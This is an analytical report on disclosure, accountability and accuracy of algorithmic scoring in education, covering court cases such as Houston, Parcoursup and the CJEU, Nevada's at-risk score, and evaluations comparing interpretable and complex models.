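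An Austrian court asked what information CK was entitled to. Its expert had proposed disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and, for comparison, a year of other scores produced by the same rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data went into the decision. Providing a complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this requirement, because few people could use either. An organisation must still provide an explanation when its system is complex. The Court suggested that one way to comply is to tell the person how far a change in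 their data would have led to a different result.

That can work well with a points table like the invented one for dropout risk. The school would tell the family that a suspension of two days instead of four would have removed the flag. If the record of the suspension is wrong, the family knows what to dispute. This is much harder to do for an essay. Before a student is told that "a clearer argument would have earned another point," somebody has to check that the scorer would have given the point for a clearer argument, and not just for a longer essay.

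The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally refused access if it would reveal a business secret. But this did not automatically entitle CK to see the secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would expose business secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

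For schools, the ruling's main limit is that it covers only decisions made solely by automated means. It does not cover a mark that a teacher confirms after reading the essay, but it may cover one that a teacher merely clicks to approve, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA the same court treated a score as an automated decision if its recipient draws strongly on it.

### Houston: a score that nobody could check

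From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. For at least two of those years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret from both the district and the teachers. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In three successive years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of those teachers left.

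The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to. Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to them and the share of each student's instruction credited to them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. The district also would not promptly correct a known mistake, explaining that it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's score.

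The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had held that a general account of the laboratory's methods could not replace a chance to retest the samples. The judge therefore let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that if a public body relies on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn that policy.

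The teachers lost on everything else. The claim that the scores were irrational failed because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and the equal protection claim failed with it. The judge also rejected the claim that the system was too vague. Teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score, and a clear enough rule is not vague just because it may be unfair or prone to error. The district therefore won on whether the score measured good teaching, and the surviving claim concerned whether a teacher could verify that the company had done its own calculations correctly on the right data.

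The case never went to trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed not to use "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers. The district had already dropped SAS in 2016. The opinion rested on the teachers' protected interest in their jobs, so a student might not win the same argument over a grade. It still provides a good standard for drafting disclosure rules, which is that the person harmed by a score, or an expert acting for them, should be able to recalculate it.

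### Parcoursup: criteria published after the event

French students apply for undergraduate places through a national platform, Parcoursup. When a non-selective course has more applicants than places, a university commission ranks the applicants by its own criteria, sometimes with the help of an algorithm. A 2018 law exempted universities from the usual French duty to publish such algorithms. Only applicants could ask how the commission had assessed them and why, and only after it had rejected them. The student union UNEF challenged the exemption.

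The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the law on the condition that, once the national procedure is over, each institution publish the criteria it used to examine applicants and report the extent to which it used an algorithm. The Council accepted that secrecy protects the independence of the people who judge applications. It also noted that an algorithm could not be the only basis for a decision, and that candidates could see the general criteria before they applied. But it held that permanently withholding from the public the criteria universities had actually used would go further than protecting that independence required.

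Both sides claimed victory. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) declared an end to opacity and said that universities must now publish their algorithms. The higher education ministry said that the Council had rejected the challenge (MESRI, 2020). The decision requires less than the union claimed, since universities must disclose their criteria and the extent to which they use algorithms, but not their code. The challenge did fail, but the condition still changed what universities had to do. A later ruling dealt with the algorithms and their source code. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government welcomed that ruling as a balanced compromise with the secrecy of deliberations, which suggests that the code stayed closed to outsiders.

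The French compromise is reasonable for the public but less useful to the applicant, who may need to know the weights to check whether they were applied correctly.

### Nevada: public money and secret weights

Nevada's school districts cannot see how the score that determines part of their funding is calculated. The state used to classify students as "at risk", for funding purposes, if they qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. It then adopted a score from Infinite Campus, the company that supplies its student records system. Education Week (2024) describes a single number between 50 and 150, "like a credit score", that can change daily. Each October the state identifies the students with the lowest fifth of scores. Districts receive an extra 35 cents per dollar of basic funding for each of these students, unless the student already qualifies for certain other support.

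The switch changed the distribution of money drastically. The Commission on School Funding's *At-Risk Definition History* (2024) sets the two methods side by side:

| | School meals, fiscal year 2022 | Risk score, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Students funded as at risk | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Amount per student | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The state was spending over three times as much on about a quarter as many students. Supporters saw this as the aim, because money spread over half the state's pupils buys very little for any of them. But some districts lost funding. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that Washoe County's at-risk funding fell from $15 million to $10 million in 2024.

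The company has published the 75 factors behind the score, which include grades, absences and changes of address, but not their weights. District officials can see each student's score. The factors once included race and gender, which the company or the state later removed. Selena Torres, a state legislator who has run a charter school, objects that school leaders cannot tell why a student counts as at risk and so cannot design the right help. She also worries that a small gap in the data a school enters could cost it the money.

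The students on the list change a good deal from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, according to a presentation to the Commission on School Funding, 16,984 students lost at-risk status because their scores rose, and 19,055 gained it because theirs fell. These shifts may reflect real changes in students' lives or noise around the cut-off, and an outsider without the weights has little chance of telling which. Even the state's own evaluators had to assume the score was accurate. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) found that the score identifies a narrower group than measures of poverty do, but its claim that the score is also more precise begins with the words "Assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies" a student's risk.

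The dispute has led to many meetings but no disclosure. In August 2025, members of a state subcommittee voiced concern about the score, and their expert advisers warned against relying too much on opaque algorithms, but minutes from the Nevada Department of Education (2025) record no formal action. In December, the Commission on School Funding (2025) noted that Nevada still used the score while most other states relied mainly on family poverty. A proposal in the Commission on School Funding (2026) slides from May would remove the one-fifth cut-off from the law and let the state board decide how many pupils qualify, but it would not disclose the score's weights. Nevada would have been in a far stronger position if it had asked for the weights before signing the contract.

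### What students make of an open grader

Few experiments have tested how disclosure affects students. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in an introductory programming course at a large American public university. For a little extra credit, 155 students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-4 marked their answers and gave feedback.

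The 74 students in the control group learned only that an AI system would grade them. The other 81 also read that the developers had used real student answers, that the grader was about as accurate as human graders, that it judged overall meaning and not keywords, and that it was occasionally wrong, in which case students could reword the answer. They then took a quiz on this short statement, which they could attempt several times. Beside each exercise, they saw how many real answers the researchers had tested the grader on and how accurate it had been.

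Both groups then rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the disclosure had no effect.

| Statement | Told about the grader | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me improve | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I am satisfied overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
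| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Students who knew more about the grader thought it was more accurate, but they were no keener to have it mark their exams. They also wrote more when asked for any other comments, averaging 34 characters compared with 13 for the others.

This is weak support for disclosure. The researchers compared responses to nine statements. If nothing had changed, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, assuming the responses were independent. The treatment combined a statement, a quiz and accuracy figures, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Both groups already liked the grader, the stakes were low, and students on the course could already appeal against automated grades.

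A more basic problem with using the result to argue for transparency is that the trial showed students' opinion of the grader went up, but did not test whether that opinion became more correct or whether students got better at spotting the grader's mistakes. A provider could raise opinions just as well by publishing its best figures. The researchers aimed for accuracy above 80% on at least 20 student answers per question. A grader that gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%, so the sample size should be reported with the percentage. A disclosure rule should be judged by whether it helps people catch more errors, even if they end up trusting the system less.

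### Gaming, trade secrets and unread notices

Opponents of disclosure worry that people will exploit what they learn, for example by padding their essays once they discover that a scorer rewards length. That can happen, but the fault lies in the scorer, and secrecy mostly delays the discovery. Secrecy also encourages bad guesses. Earlier research that Orgill and colleagues describe found that some students answered badly because they wrongly believed a grader looked only for keywords. In Nevada, the factors are public and a school gains money when its students' scores fall, so it already has some reason to record every absence. Publishing the weights might strengthen that incentive, but it would also show auditors which entries to check first.

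This worry is stronger for exam monitoring, because a student who knew exactly which eye movements trigger a flag could avoid them. In this case, the exact rule can go only to the auditor, while the public gets the error rates and students are told what kinds of behaviour the tool records. Timing helps with admissions, because French universities don't have to publish their criteria until it is too late for that year's applicants to adapt to them, though the next year's applicants still can.

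Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, since one that has to show its weights to every competitor may stop developing the product. But most of what the public, schools and students need, such as error counts, inputs and the reasons for one result, reveals little that a rival could copy. Colorado's law requires explanations without requiring disclosure of source code or model weights. The auditor can see the rest in confidence, as in the procedure that the Court of Justice laid down for authorities and courts. Some providers will refuse even that. After the Houston settlement, the American Federation of Teachers said that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. A school that insists on a score people can check may therefore have to do without the product. That is worth accepting for decisions that can deprive people of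 a job or a qualification, but probably not for a practice tutor.

Most students don't read disclosure notices, and the programming experiment used a quiz to make sure they paid attention. But a register can work even if hardly any parents open it, because a reporter or a union needs to read it only once. Students have much more reason to read about a grading system when it has just given them a bad grade, so the reasons sent with the result should include most of the detail, and the notice beforehand can be short.

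### A notice for an essay scorer, good and bad

With invented figures, a school could tell its students this:

> A computer program will give your history essay its first score, from 1 to 6, which counts for 20% of your course grade. The program was trained on 3,000 essays that teachers had already scored. It uses only the text of your essay, not your name, school record or earlier grades. Last spring we tested it on 1,000 new essays. It gave the same score as a teacher on 760, was off by one point on 220, and was off by more on 20. For students still learning English, it gave the same score on 130 of 200. If the program's score is uncertain, a teacher will score your essay as well. You can also request this, free of charge, by writing to the assessment office within ten school days of getting your result. In either case, the teacher's score replaces the program's. The office will also explain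 how you got your score.

Students can learn from this which piece of work is involved, how often the program disagrees with a teacher, and what to do if a score looks wrong. The worse figure for English learners should be published, even though it is uncomfortable, because those students have the most reason to ask for a second opinion.

Now suppose that the school's lawyers start from Article 26(11) instead:

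> Our staff use a high-risk AI system to help evaluate your learning outcomes. We are committed to fair and accurate assessment, and appropriate human oversight is in place. You can contact us for more information.

This appears to satisfy the article, which requires only that people be told they are subject to the system. A student could not tell from it whether the program scores an essay, a quiz or both, or whether a teacher ever reads the work. The commitment to fairness contains no fact that anyone could check.

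A rule can prevent this by listing the facts a notice must contain: the piece of work, the consequence, the inputs, the test counts and the way to object. The school can then give a draft of the notice to a dozen students and quiz them on it, as in the programming experiment. If most can't say how often the program is wrong or whom to write to, the notice needs rewriting.

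## Measuring accuracy and what an interpretable model gives up

The error rates a provider discloses depend on how it measured them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it while in use, and providers must declare the level and the measure in the instructions. But the article sets no minimum and names no measure. A provider can pick the measure on which its product scores best, test the product on students much like those in its training data, and compare it with a weak alternative. Each of these choices can make a complex model look better than it is, so a school that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model has to rule them out in advance.

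### What AUC and weighted kappa measure

Researchers mostly compare risk scores by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of at-risk students flagged against the false alarm rate at every threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen at-risk student has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen student who is not at risk. Suppose two students who will drop out have risk scores of 70 and 40, and three who will graduate have scores of 50, 30 and 20. The student who will drop out has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a dropout and a graduate, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

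AUC does not show how many of the students on a counsellor's list need help. Perdomo and colleagues report that Wisconsin's dropout scores had an AUC of 0.80, yet 70% of the high-risk group graduated on time. This happened because only about a tenth of all students failed to graduate on time, so even a fairly small share of the on-time graduates outnumbered them on the list. Two models can also have the same AUC but differ at the top of the ranking, the part that matters most to a school that can help only 15 students in every 100.

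Essay scores need another measure, because an error of three points is much worse than an error of one. Quadratic weighted kappa squares each disagreement between the machine and a human scorer:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement observed) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

"By chance" means pairing the machine's scores with the human scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than random pairing would produce.

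The invented essay scorer in the school notice above was off by one point on 220 of 1,000 essays and by two or more points on another 20. If those 20 errors were all of two points, the average squared disagreement is (220 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.30. If the teacher's and the machine's scores have the same average and each has a variance of 1, pairing them at random gives an expected disagreement of 2, and kappa is 0.85. In a school where the essays are more alike and the variance is only 0.4, the expected disagreement is 0.8 and the same mistakes give a kappa of about 0.63. A provider that tests on a wide mix of essays will therefore tend to report a higher kappa than one that tests in a single selective school.

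Kappa can also hide a consistent error. If the teacher's scores have a variance of 1, a machine that gives every essay one point more than the teacher does will have a kappa of 0.67, even though the two never agree. Requirements should therefore also include the counts and the kappa between two human scorers on the same essays. The human kappa is useful because if a machine agrees with one teacher about as well as a second teacher does, it has little room left to improve on this measure.

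### Setting up a fair comparison

Before comparing models, the school decides when it needs the scores, what it will do with them and how many students it can help. The example district needs them at the start of ninth grade and can help 1,500 students. Each model ranks all 10,000 ninth-graders by risk, and the evaluator counts how many of its top 1,500 do not graduate on time. Neither provider can then gain by choosing a convenient threshold. The date matters too, because a model that uses spring grades will look more accurate than one that runs in September, when there is more time to help.

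The test students should come from later years than the training students, and some should come from schools that are not in the training data. A random split of one set of records is easier, but it tests the model on classmates of the students it was trained on. Several years can separate the students a model is trained on from those it scores. Wisconsin trained its model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because later students had not yet reached graduation. An early estimate put the system's AUC at 0.86, but Perdomo and colleagues measured 0.80 on the students it later scored.

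Developers should put as much work into the interpretable model as into the complex one. They should give both the same inputs and try several forms of the interpretable model, such as a regression with few terms, a points table and a small tree. They should also spend equal effort on tuning, which means choosing the settings that training does not fix by itself, and should not tune either model on the students set aside for the test. Both models should also be compared with a very simple baseline, such as ranking students by last year's grades. If neither is clearly more accurate than the baseline, the district can end the comparison there.

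Finally, the evaluator reports the uncertainty. With small data sets, the evaluator repeats the split many times and gives the average and spread of the results. The most important number is the difference between the two models' results on the same students, which needs its own margin of error.

### A headline of 86% and an average of 80%

A headline accuracy figure can be far from a fair comparison of models. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Student Academic Performance Prediction*, Sandeepa and Mohottala (2025) used 480 records from schools in Jordan to predict whether a student's marks in a subject would be low, middling or high. Their abstract leads with a neural network's "maximum accuracy" of 86.46%. That is the best result from any single test in the study, and it matches 83 correct predictions out of 96, so it may be based on fewer than a hundred students.

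The abstract also reports accuracy under ten-fold cross-validation, which is a fairer measure. The researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The network averaged 79.58%, against 99.65% on the data it had trained on, which suggests that it had largely memorised its training examples. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, averaged 75.0%.

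A provider that compared the network's best single result with the regression's average would advertise a gap of more than 11 points, although the two averages differ by only 4.6. When Sandeepa and Mohottala repeated a random split 100 times, the gap between the averages shrank to 2.7 points, and the network's accuracy varied between splits with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. In five-fold cross-validation, the regression beat the network by 63.1% to 61.0%, and a single decision tree got 73.3%. They suspect that the way the data was divided into five parts distorted those results. That may be true, but a ranking that depends on how the data is divided is a poor basis for a purchase. They still conclude that the network's results "strongly suggest" that neural networks can learn well from little data.

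### Predicting grades from student records

In *Interpretable Models Do Not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success*, Kung and Yu (2021) ran a more careful comparison, using records for 1,971 students in ten introductory online science and technology courses at an American public university. The inputs were the students' backgrounds, their earlier grades, and their clicks and time on the course website during the first two weeks. The models predicted whether a student would finish above the class median, and whether the student's grades over the following year would be above it. Guessing would be right about half the time. Kung and Yu held out one course at a time, training each model on the other courses and testing it on the one held out.

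| Model | Course result | Next year's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| Single decision tree | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 65.9% | 64.4% |

The regression beat the random forest by half a point on course results, a difference of about ten students that could easily be luck. Kung and Yu call it marginally better and found no statistically significant difference. The other simple models did worse. A school that had tried only a single tree would have concluded that interpretability lowers accuracy on course results by nearly three points, and one that had tried only naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as if they were unrelated, would have estimated an even larger loss. The comparison left out neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds each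 new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so it may have missed the strongest complex model.

On small data sets, more complex models can perform worse. *Investigating the Efficacy and Interpretability of ML Classifiers for Student Performance Prediction* (2026) compared eight methods on records from two Portuguese secondary schools, covering 394 students in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese, with 45 inputs per student and 50 random splits per method. The most complex method, a deep network with a form of memory, had the lowest average AUC in mathematics and sometimes did worse than guessing. Lasso regression, which drives the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, was among the best on AUC, but its results varied a lot from split to split. A random forest's results varied less. The paper classifies the forest as interpretable because it ranks its inputs by importance, but nobody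 can follow a prediction through hundreds of trees. A school that needs a model its staff can work through would therefore have to accept the regression's instability or collect more data.

To predict who would pass mathematics, one of the accurate methods relied almost entirely on the grade from the previous term, a rule a teacher can apply without software. Every method in the benchmark did worse without the two earlier grades, and some splits gave results below chance. Much of the accuracy had come from using earlier grades from the same year to predict the final grade.

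The same experiment shows how the F-score can mislead. Only 15% of the students failed Portuguese. Without the earlier grades, the methods' AUC fell sharply, but their F-score stayed high. The F-score combines precision with the share of a chosen group that the model finds, and here that group was the students who passed. A model that labelled nearly everyone a pass therefore scored well while missing the students who needed help.

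*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the broadest test of how well complex methods predict children's lives. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams saw six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grade average, for half the families and had to predict them for the other half.

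The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for every child and 1 for a perfect model. The best entry for grades scored about 0.2, so its typical error was only about a tenth smaller than that from predicting the average. A regression with four inputs (the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the child's school performance at age nine) was only slightly worse and beat many of the entries. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that even this small lead slightly overstates the best entry's advantage, because they picked the winner and measured its accuracy on the same families.

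The pattern of errors helps to explain why complex models improved accuracy so little. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and nearly every team did badly on the same children, often those with unusually high or low grades. The information needed to predict these children's outcomes was mostly missing from the data, or perhaps the outcomes were unpredictable, so a better method could add little. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the use, whether a complex model outperforms a simple one or an expert in their own setting, and whether any gain justifies the work of building, testing and understanding it.

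For records of grades, absences and family background, there is almost no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Deployers should expect a good regression to come within a point or two of any other model's accuracy. A provider that reports a much larger gap should have to show that it seriously tried to build a good regression.

### Estimating what a student knows

A tutoring system records a long sequence of a student's answers rather than a few facts about the student. Knowledge tracing uses these answers to predict whether the student will get the next question right, and complex models are more likely to have an advantage with this kind of data.

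The traditional method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. It uses four probabilities for each skill: the chance that the student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each step, the chance of a lucky guess and the chance of a slip. A teacher can check every step of the calculation. Suppose the estimated chance that a student can add fractions is 50%, with a 20% chance of guessing, a 10% chance of slipping and a 10% chance of learning at each step. After a right answer, the chance that the student already knew the skill is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 82%. Including the chance that the student has just learned it raises the estimate to 84%. After a wrong answer, the estimate would instead fall to 20%.

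In 2015, deep knowledge tracing replaced this with a recurrent neural network, which reads the whole sequence of answers and updates a long list of internal numbers after each one. It seemed far more accurate. But Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, pointed out that the comparison had left out improvements to the Bayesian model that other researchers had already published. Once they added these, its performance was indistinguishable from the network's. A 2020 review, *What's happened in MOOC Posts Analysis, Knowledge Tracing and Peer Feedbacks?*, calls the 2015 paper controversial and describes a series of studies that questioned its results. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, replaced the part of the network that produces the prediction with a simpler one, sometimes with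 fewer parameters, and got better predictions on several data sets.

The gap has not closed everywhere. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026) re-ran a comparison on 41,228 answers by 623 students, none of whom were in the training data. The table gives the results, including the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better).

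| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate for each skill | 0.623 | 0.210 |
| Bayesian tracing, fixed settings | 0.675 | 0.219 |
| Bayesian tracing, tuned settings | 0.672 | 0.202 |
| Logistic regression on past successes and failures | 0.698 | 0.198 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.747 | 0.180 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, the network rates the right one as more likely to be correct about five percentage points more often than the regression does. In Kung and Yu's comparison, the regression did at least as well as every complex model, but here it does worse. This result comes from a single split of the students, though, and the models' ranking depends on how much of each student's history they can use. A Bayesian model with the 2016 improvements might also have done better than the plain ones here. Of the two Bayesian models, the fixed version ranks answers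 slightly better, but its probabilities are less accurate than predicting the average success rate every time. This matters for a tutor that uses those probabilities to decide when students advance.

That threshold can matter more than the AUC. According to *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), models that predict about equally well can still spread their scores differently and so advance different students. If a school changes models but keeps the old threshold, its students may move on much earlier or later than before.

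The largest models have not been the most accurate at this task. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), four general language models without task-specific training predicted between 52.3% and 56.2% of answers correctly, while predicting "correct" every time would have scored 51.3%. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Abboud (2026) found that small specialised models were more accurate than several language models and cost orders of magnitude less to run. Newer language models may do better, but a provider should have to show that they do.

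A tutor's purpose is to help students learn, not to predict their next answer. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) kept the classic Bayesian model in its comparison because extensive evidence already showed that the model's estimates predict results on tests taken outside the tutor. For the tutor as a whole, the counterpart of accuracy is how much students learn, preferably measured in a trial that randomly assigns access. Among the trials reported in 2026, Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, and the gains were much the same with or without the AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found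 that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

### Scoring essays

The trade-off is hard to avoid in essay scoring because no short formula can capture an argument. A feature-based scorer counts and weights features such as length, spelling errors and words shared with the question, while a neural scorer takes the words themselves as input.

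*A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (Taghipour and Ng, 2016) compared neural and feature-based scoring on a public collection of essays written for eight tasks. The neural network reached an average weighted kappa of 0.761, and the best feature-based scorer reached 0.705. That scorer also counted words and short phrases, far too many for a teacher to go through, so a scorer that a teacher could follow in full would probably have done worse. *Can Large Language Models Automatically Score Proficiency of Written Essays?* (Mansour and colleagues, 2024) tested the general chatbots ChatGPT and Llama on the same collection and found that both performed worse than models trained for the task.

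The chatbots in these results date from 2024 and are several generations old, so a school should not assume that a current one would do worse or better in the same comparison. The public essays are also a poor test for a language model because they may have been in its training data. The school needs its own recent essays, marked by two teachers who don't see each other's scores. A feature-based scorer, a trained model and a chatbot should all score those same essays.

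A higher kappa is still not enough reason to choose a scorer. Longer essays tend to be better, so a scorer can agree with teachers quite well just by rewarding length. A sensible test therefore includes deliberately padded or scrambled essays. Anyone can see how much weight a feature-based scorer gives to length, which is an advantage that kappa doesn't measure.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's system is the best-documented case of a complex model used in schools, and it shows that accuracy may matter little when a school has no reliable way to help students. The state trained new models each year for each grade, combining random forests, gradient-boosted trees and similar methods. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 students whom the system had scored in eighth grade. It did sort them by risk, with on-time graduation rates of nearly 97% in the low-risk group, 83% in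 the moderate-risk group and just under 70% in the high-risk group, which contained about 11% of students.

The scores were much less reliable as percentage chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues found that they consistently understated students' chances. White students with scores of about 35 graduated around 80% of the time, while students who were not White graduated at that rate when their scores were about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before others who were equally at risk.

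The Markup's investigation seems to find the opposite. It uncovered a 2021 internal state analysis in which the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Both findings can be true if the false alarm rate is the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged. In 2019–20, 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with over 94% of White students. When a group has lower scores overall, more of its graduates fall below the system's threshold, even if its predictions are less pessimistic for each of them.

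It is less certain that the scores helped students. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below the high-risk threshold with students just above it, who had almost the same score but a different label. A jump in graduation at the threshold would therefore be the effect of the label. They estimate that changing a student's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12. The estimate is based on 1,888 students in districts that logged in at least once a year. An effect of 5 points would be large for a coloured label, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

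An effective warning also makes the model look less accurate than it is. If a school helps a flagged student who then graduates, the evaluator counts the warning as a false alarm. If the label had raised the high-risk group's graduation rate by 5 percentage points, about 65% of the group would have graduated without it, rather than 70%. This bias is modest in Wisconsin, but it would be large in a district with a very effective programme, and that district might replace its model because it appeared inaccurate.

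Perdomo and colleagues then tested how much the data about individual students had contributed. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools, districts and communities, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk from about 40,000 who were not in the training data. Of the students selected using all the data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected without individual data. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference is irrelevant to the state's graduation rate, because both groups have plenty of room to improve, and help that raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

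That argument depends on how the help works. Each group contains about 4,400 students. If help raises every student's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, it produces 220 extra graduates in either group. If it instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, the results differ. The group picked with all the data has about 1,716 such students and the school-level group about 1,408, which gives about 215 and 176 extra graduates. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth. Perdomo and colleagues make the first, and note in its favour that the school-level group had better attendance and test scores, so its members may have been easier to help.

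Both models used gradient-boosted trees, so the comparison shows the value of the data rather than of the model type. It is still relevant to interpretability, because a state that relies on school-level facts can replace the score with a ranked list of schools, which anyone can understand. The state can then spend money on smaller classes or better buildings as well as on individual students. However, this approach can miss struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-level high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by income.

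The system ended without a public finding on these issues. In October 2023, six months after The Markup's report, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) told districts in a letter that it was pausing its early-warning systems to look for tools that met schools' current needs, without mentioning accuracy or race.

Montana uses a simpler model, which Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026) describe in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*. It is a logistic regression that uses attendance, behaviour, grades and changes of school, and leaves out race, income and disability. It flags students with a dropout risk of 15% or more, and marks those at 35% or more as extremely at risk. After adjustment for school and background, students whom schools had scored were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than students without a score. The unadjusted difference was under 1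 point and not statistically significant. Clausen and colleagues rightly do not attribute the 3-point difference to the system, because schools chose whether to join and sometimes which students to score.

In their survey, 48% of schools with the system did not use its data in most of their decisions about preventing dropout, though fewer than a quarter of the people contacted replied. This suggests a more basic obstacle than the choice of model, since a slightly higher AUC would change little in a school where nobody acts on the system's predictions. A randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, which Perdomo and colleagues summarise, found that an early-warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

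### Thirty students in the example district

Suppose the example district has run a fair comparison in which each model picks 1,500 of the 10,000 ninth-graders. Of the 1,500 students who will not graduate on time, the interpretable model finds 720 and the complex model finds 750, so their miss rates are 52% and 50%. The interpretable model's list also includes 780 students who will graduate on time, compared with 750 on the complex model's list.

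The first check is whether the 30-student gap between the models could be due to chance. If each at-risk student counts as an independent draw, the standard error of the complex model's 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,500), or 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.5 points, or 38 students. The 95% range is therefore 712 to 788 students for the complex model and 682 to 758 for the interpretable one, so the ranges overlap considerably. If the district had tested the models on separate groups of 1,500 at-risk students, the margin on the difference would be about 54 students, so a gap of 30 could be due to chance.

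But both models faced the same students. Many of these are easy for both models or hard for both, and they reveal nothing about which is better. Only the students whom one model finds and the other misses can separate them. If the complex model alone finds b students and the interpretable model alone finds c, the difference is b − c, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/1,500). The totals of 750 and 720 fit many values of b and c, including these two:

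| At-risk students | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 690 | 510 |
| Found only by the complex model | 60 | 240 |
| Found only by the interpretable model | 30 | 210 |
| Found by neither | 720 | 540 |
| Difference, with 95% margin | 30 ± 19 | 30 ± 42 |

If the models mostly agree, the complex one is very probably better, by between 11 and 49 students. If they often disagree, the true difference could range from 12 students in favour of the interpretable model to 72 in favour of the complex one. A district can't tell which case applies from the two totals alone, so the contract should require the provider to publish all four counts. The counts also show how many students the choice of product affects. When the models often disagree, whether 450 at-risk students get help depends on which product the district bought.

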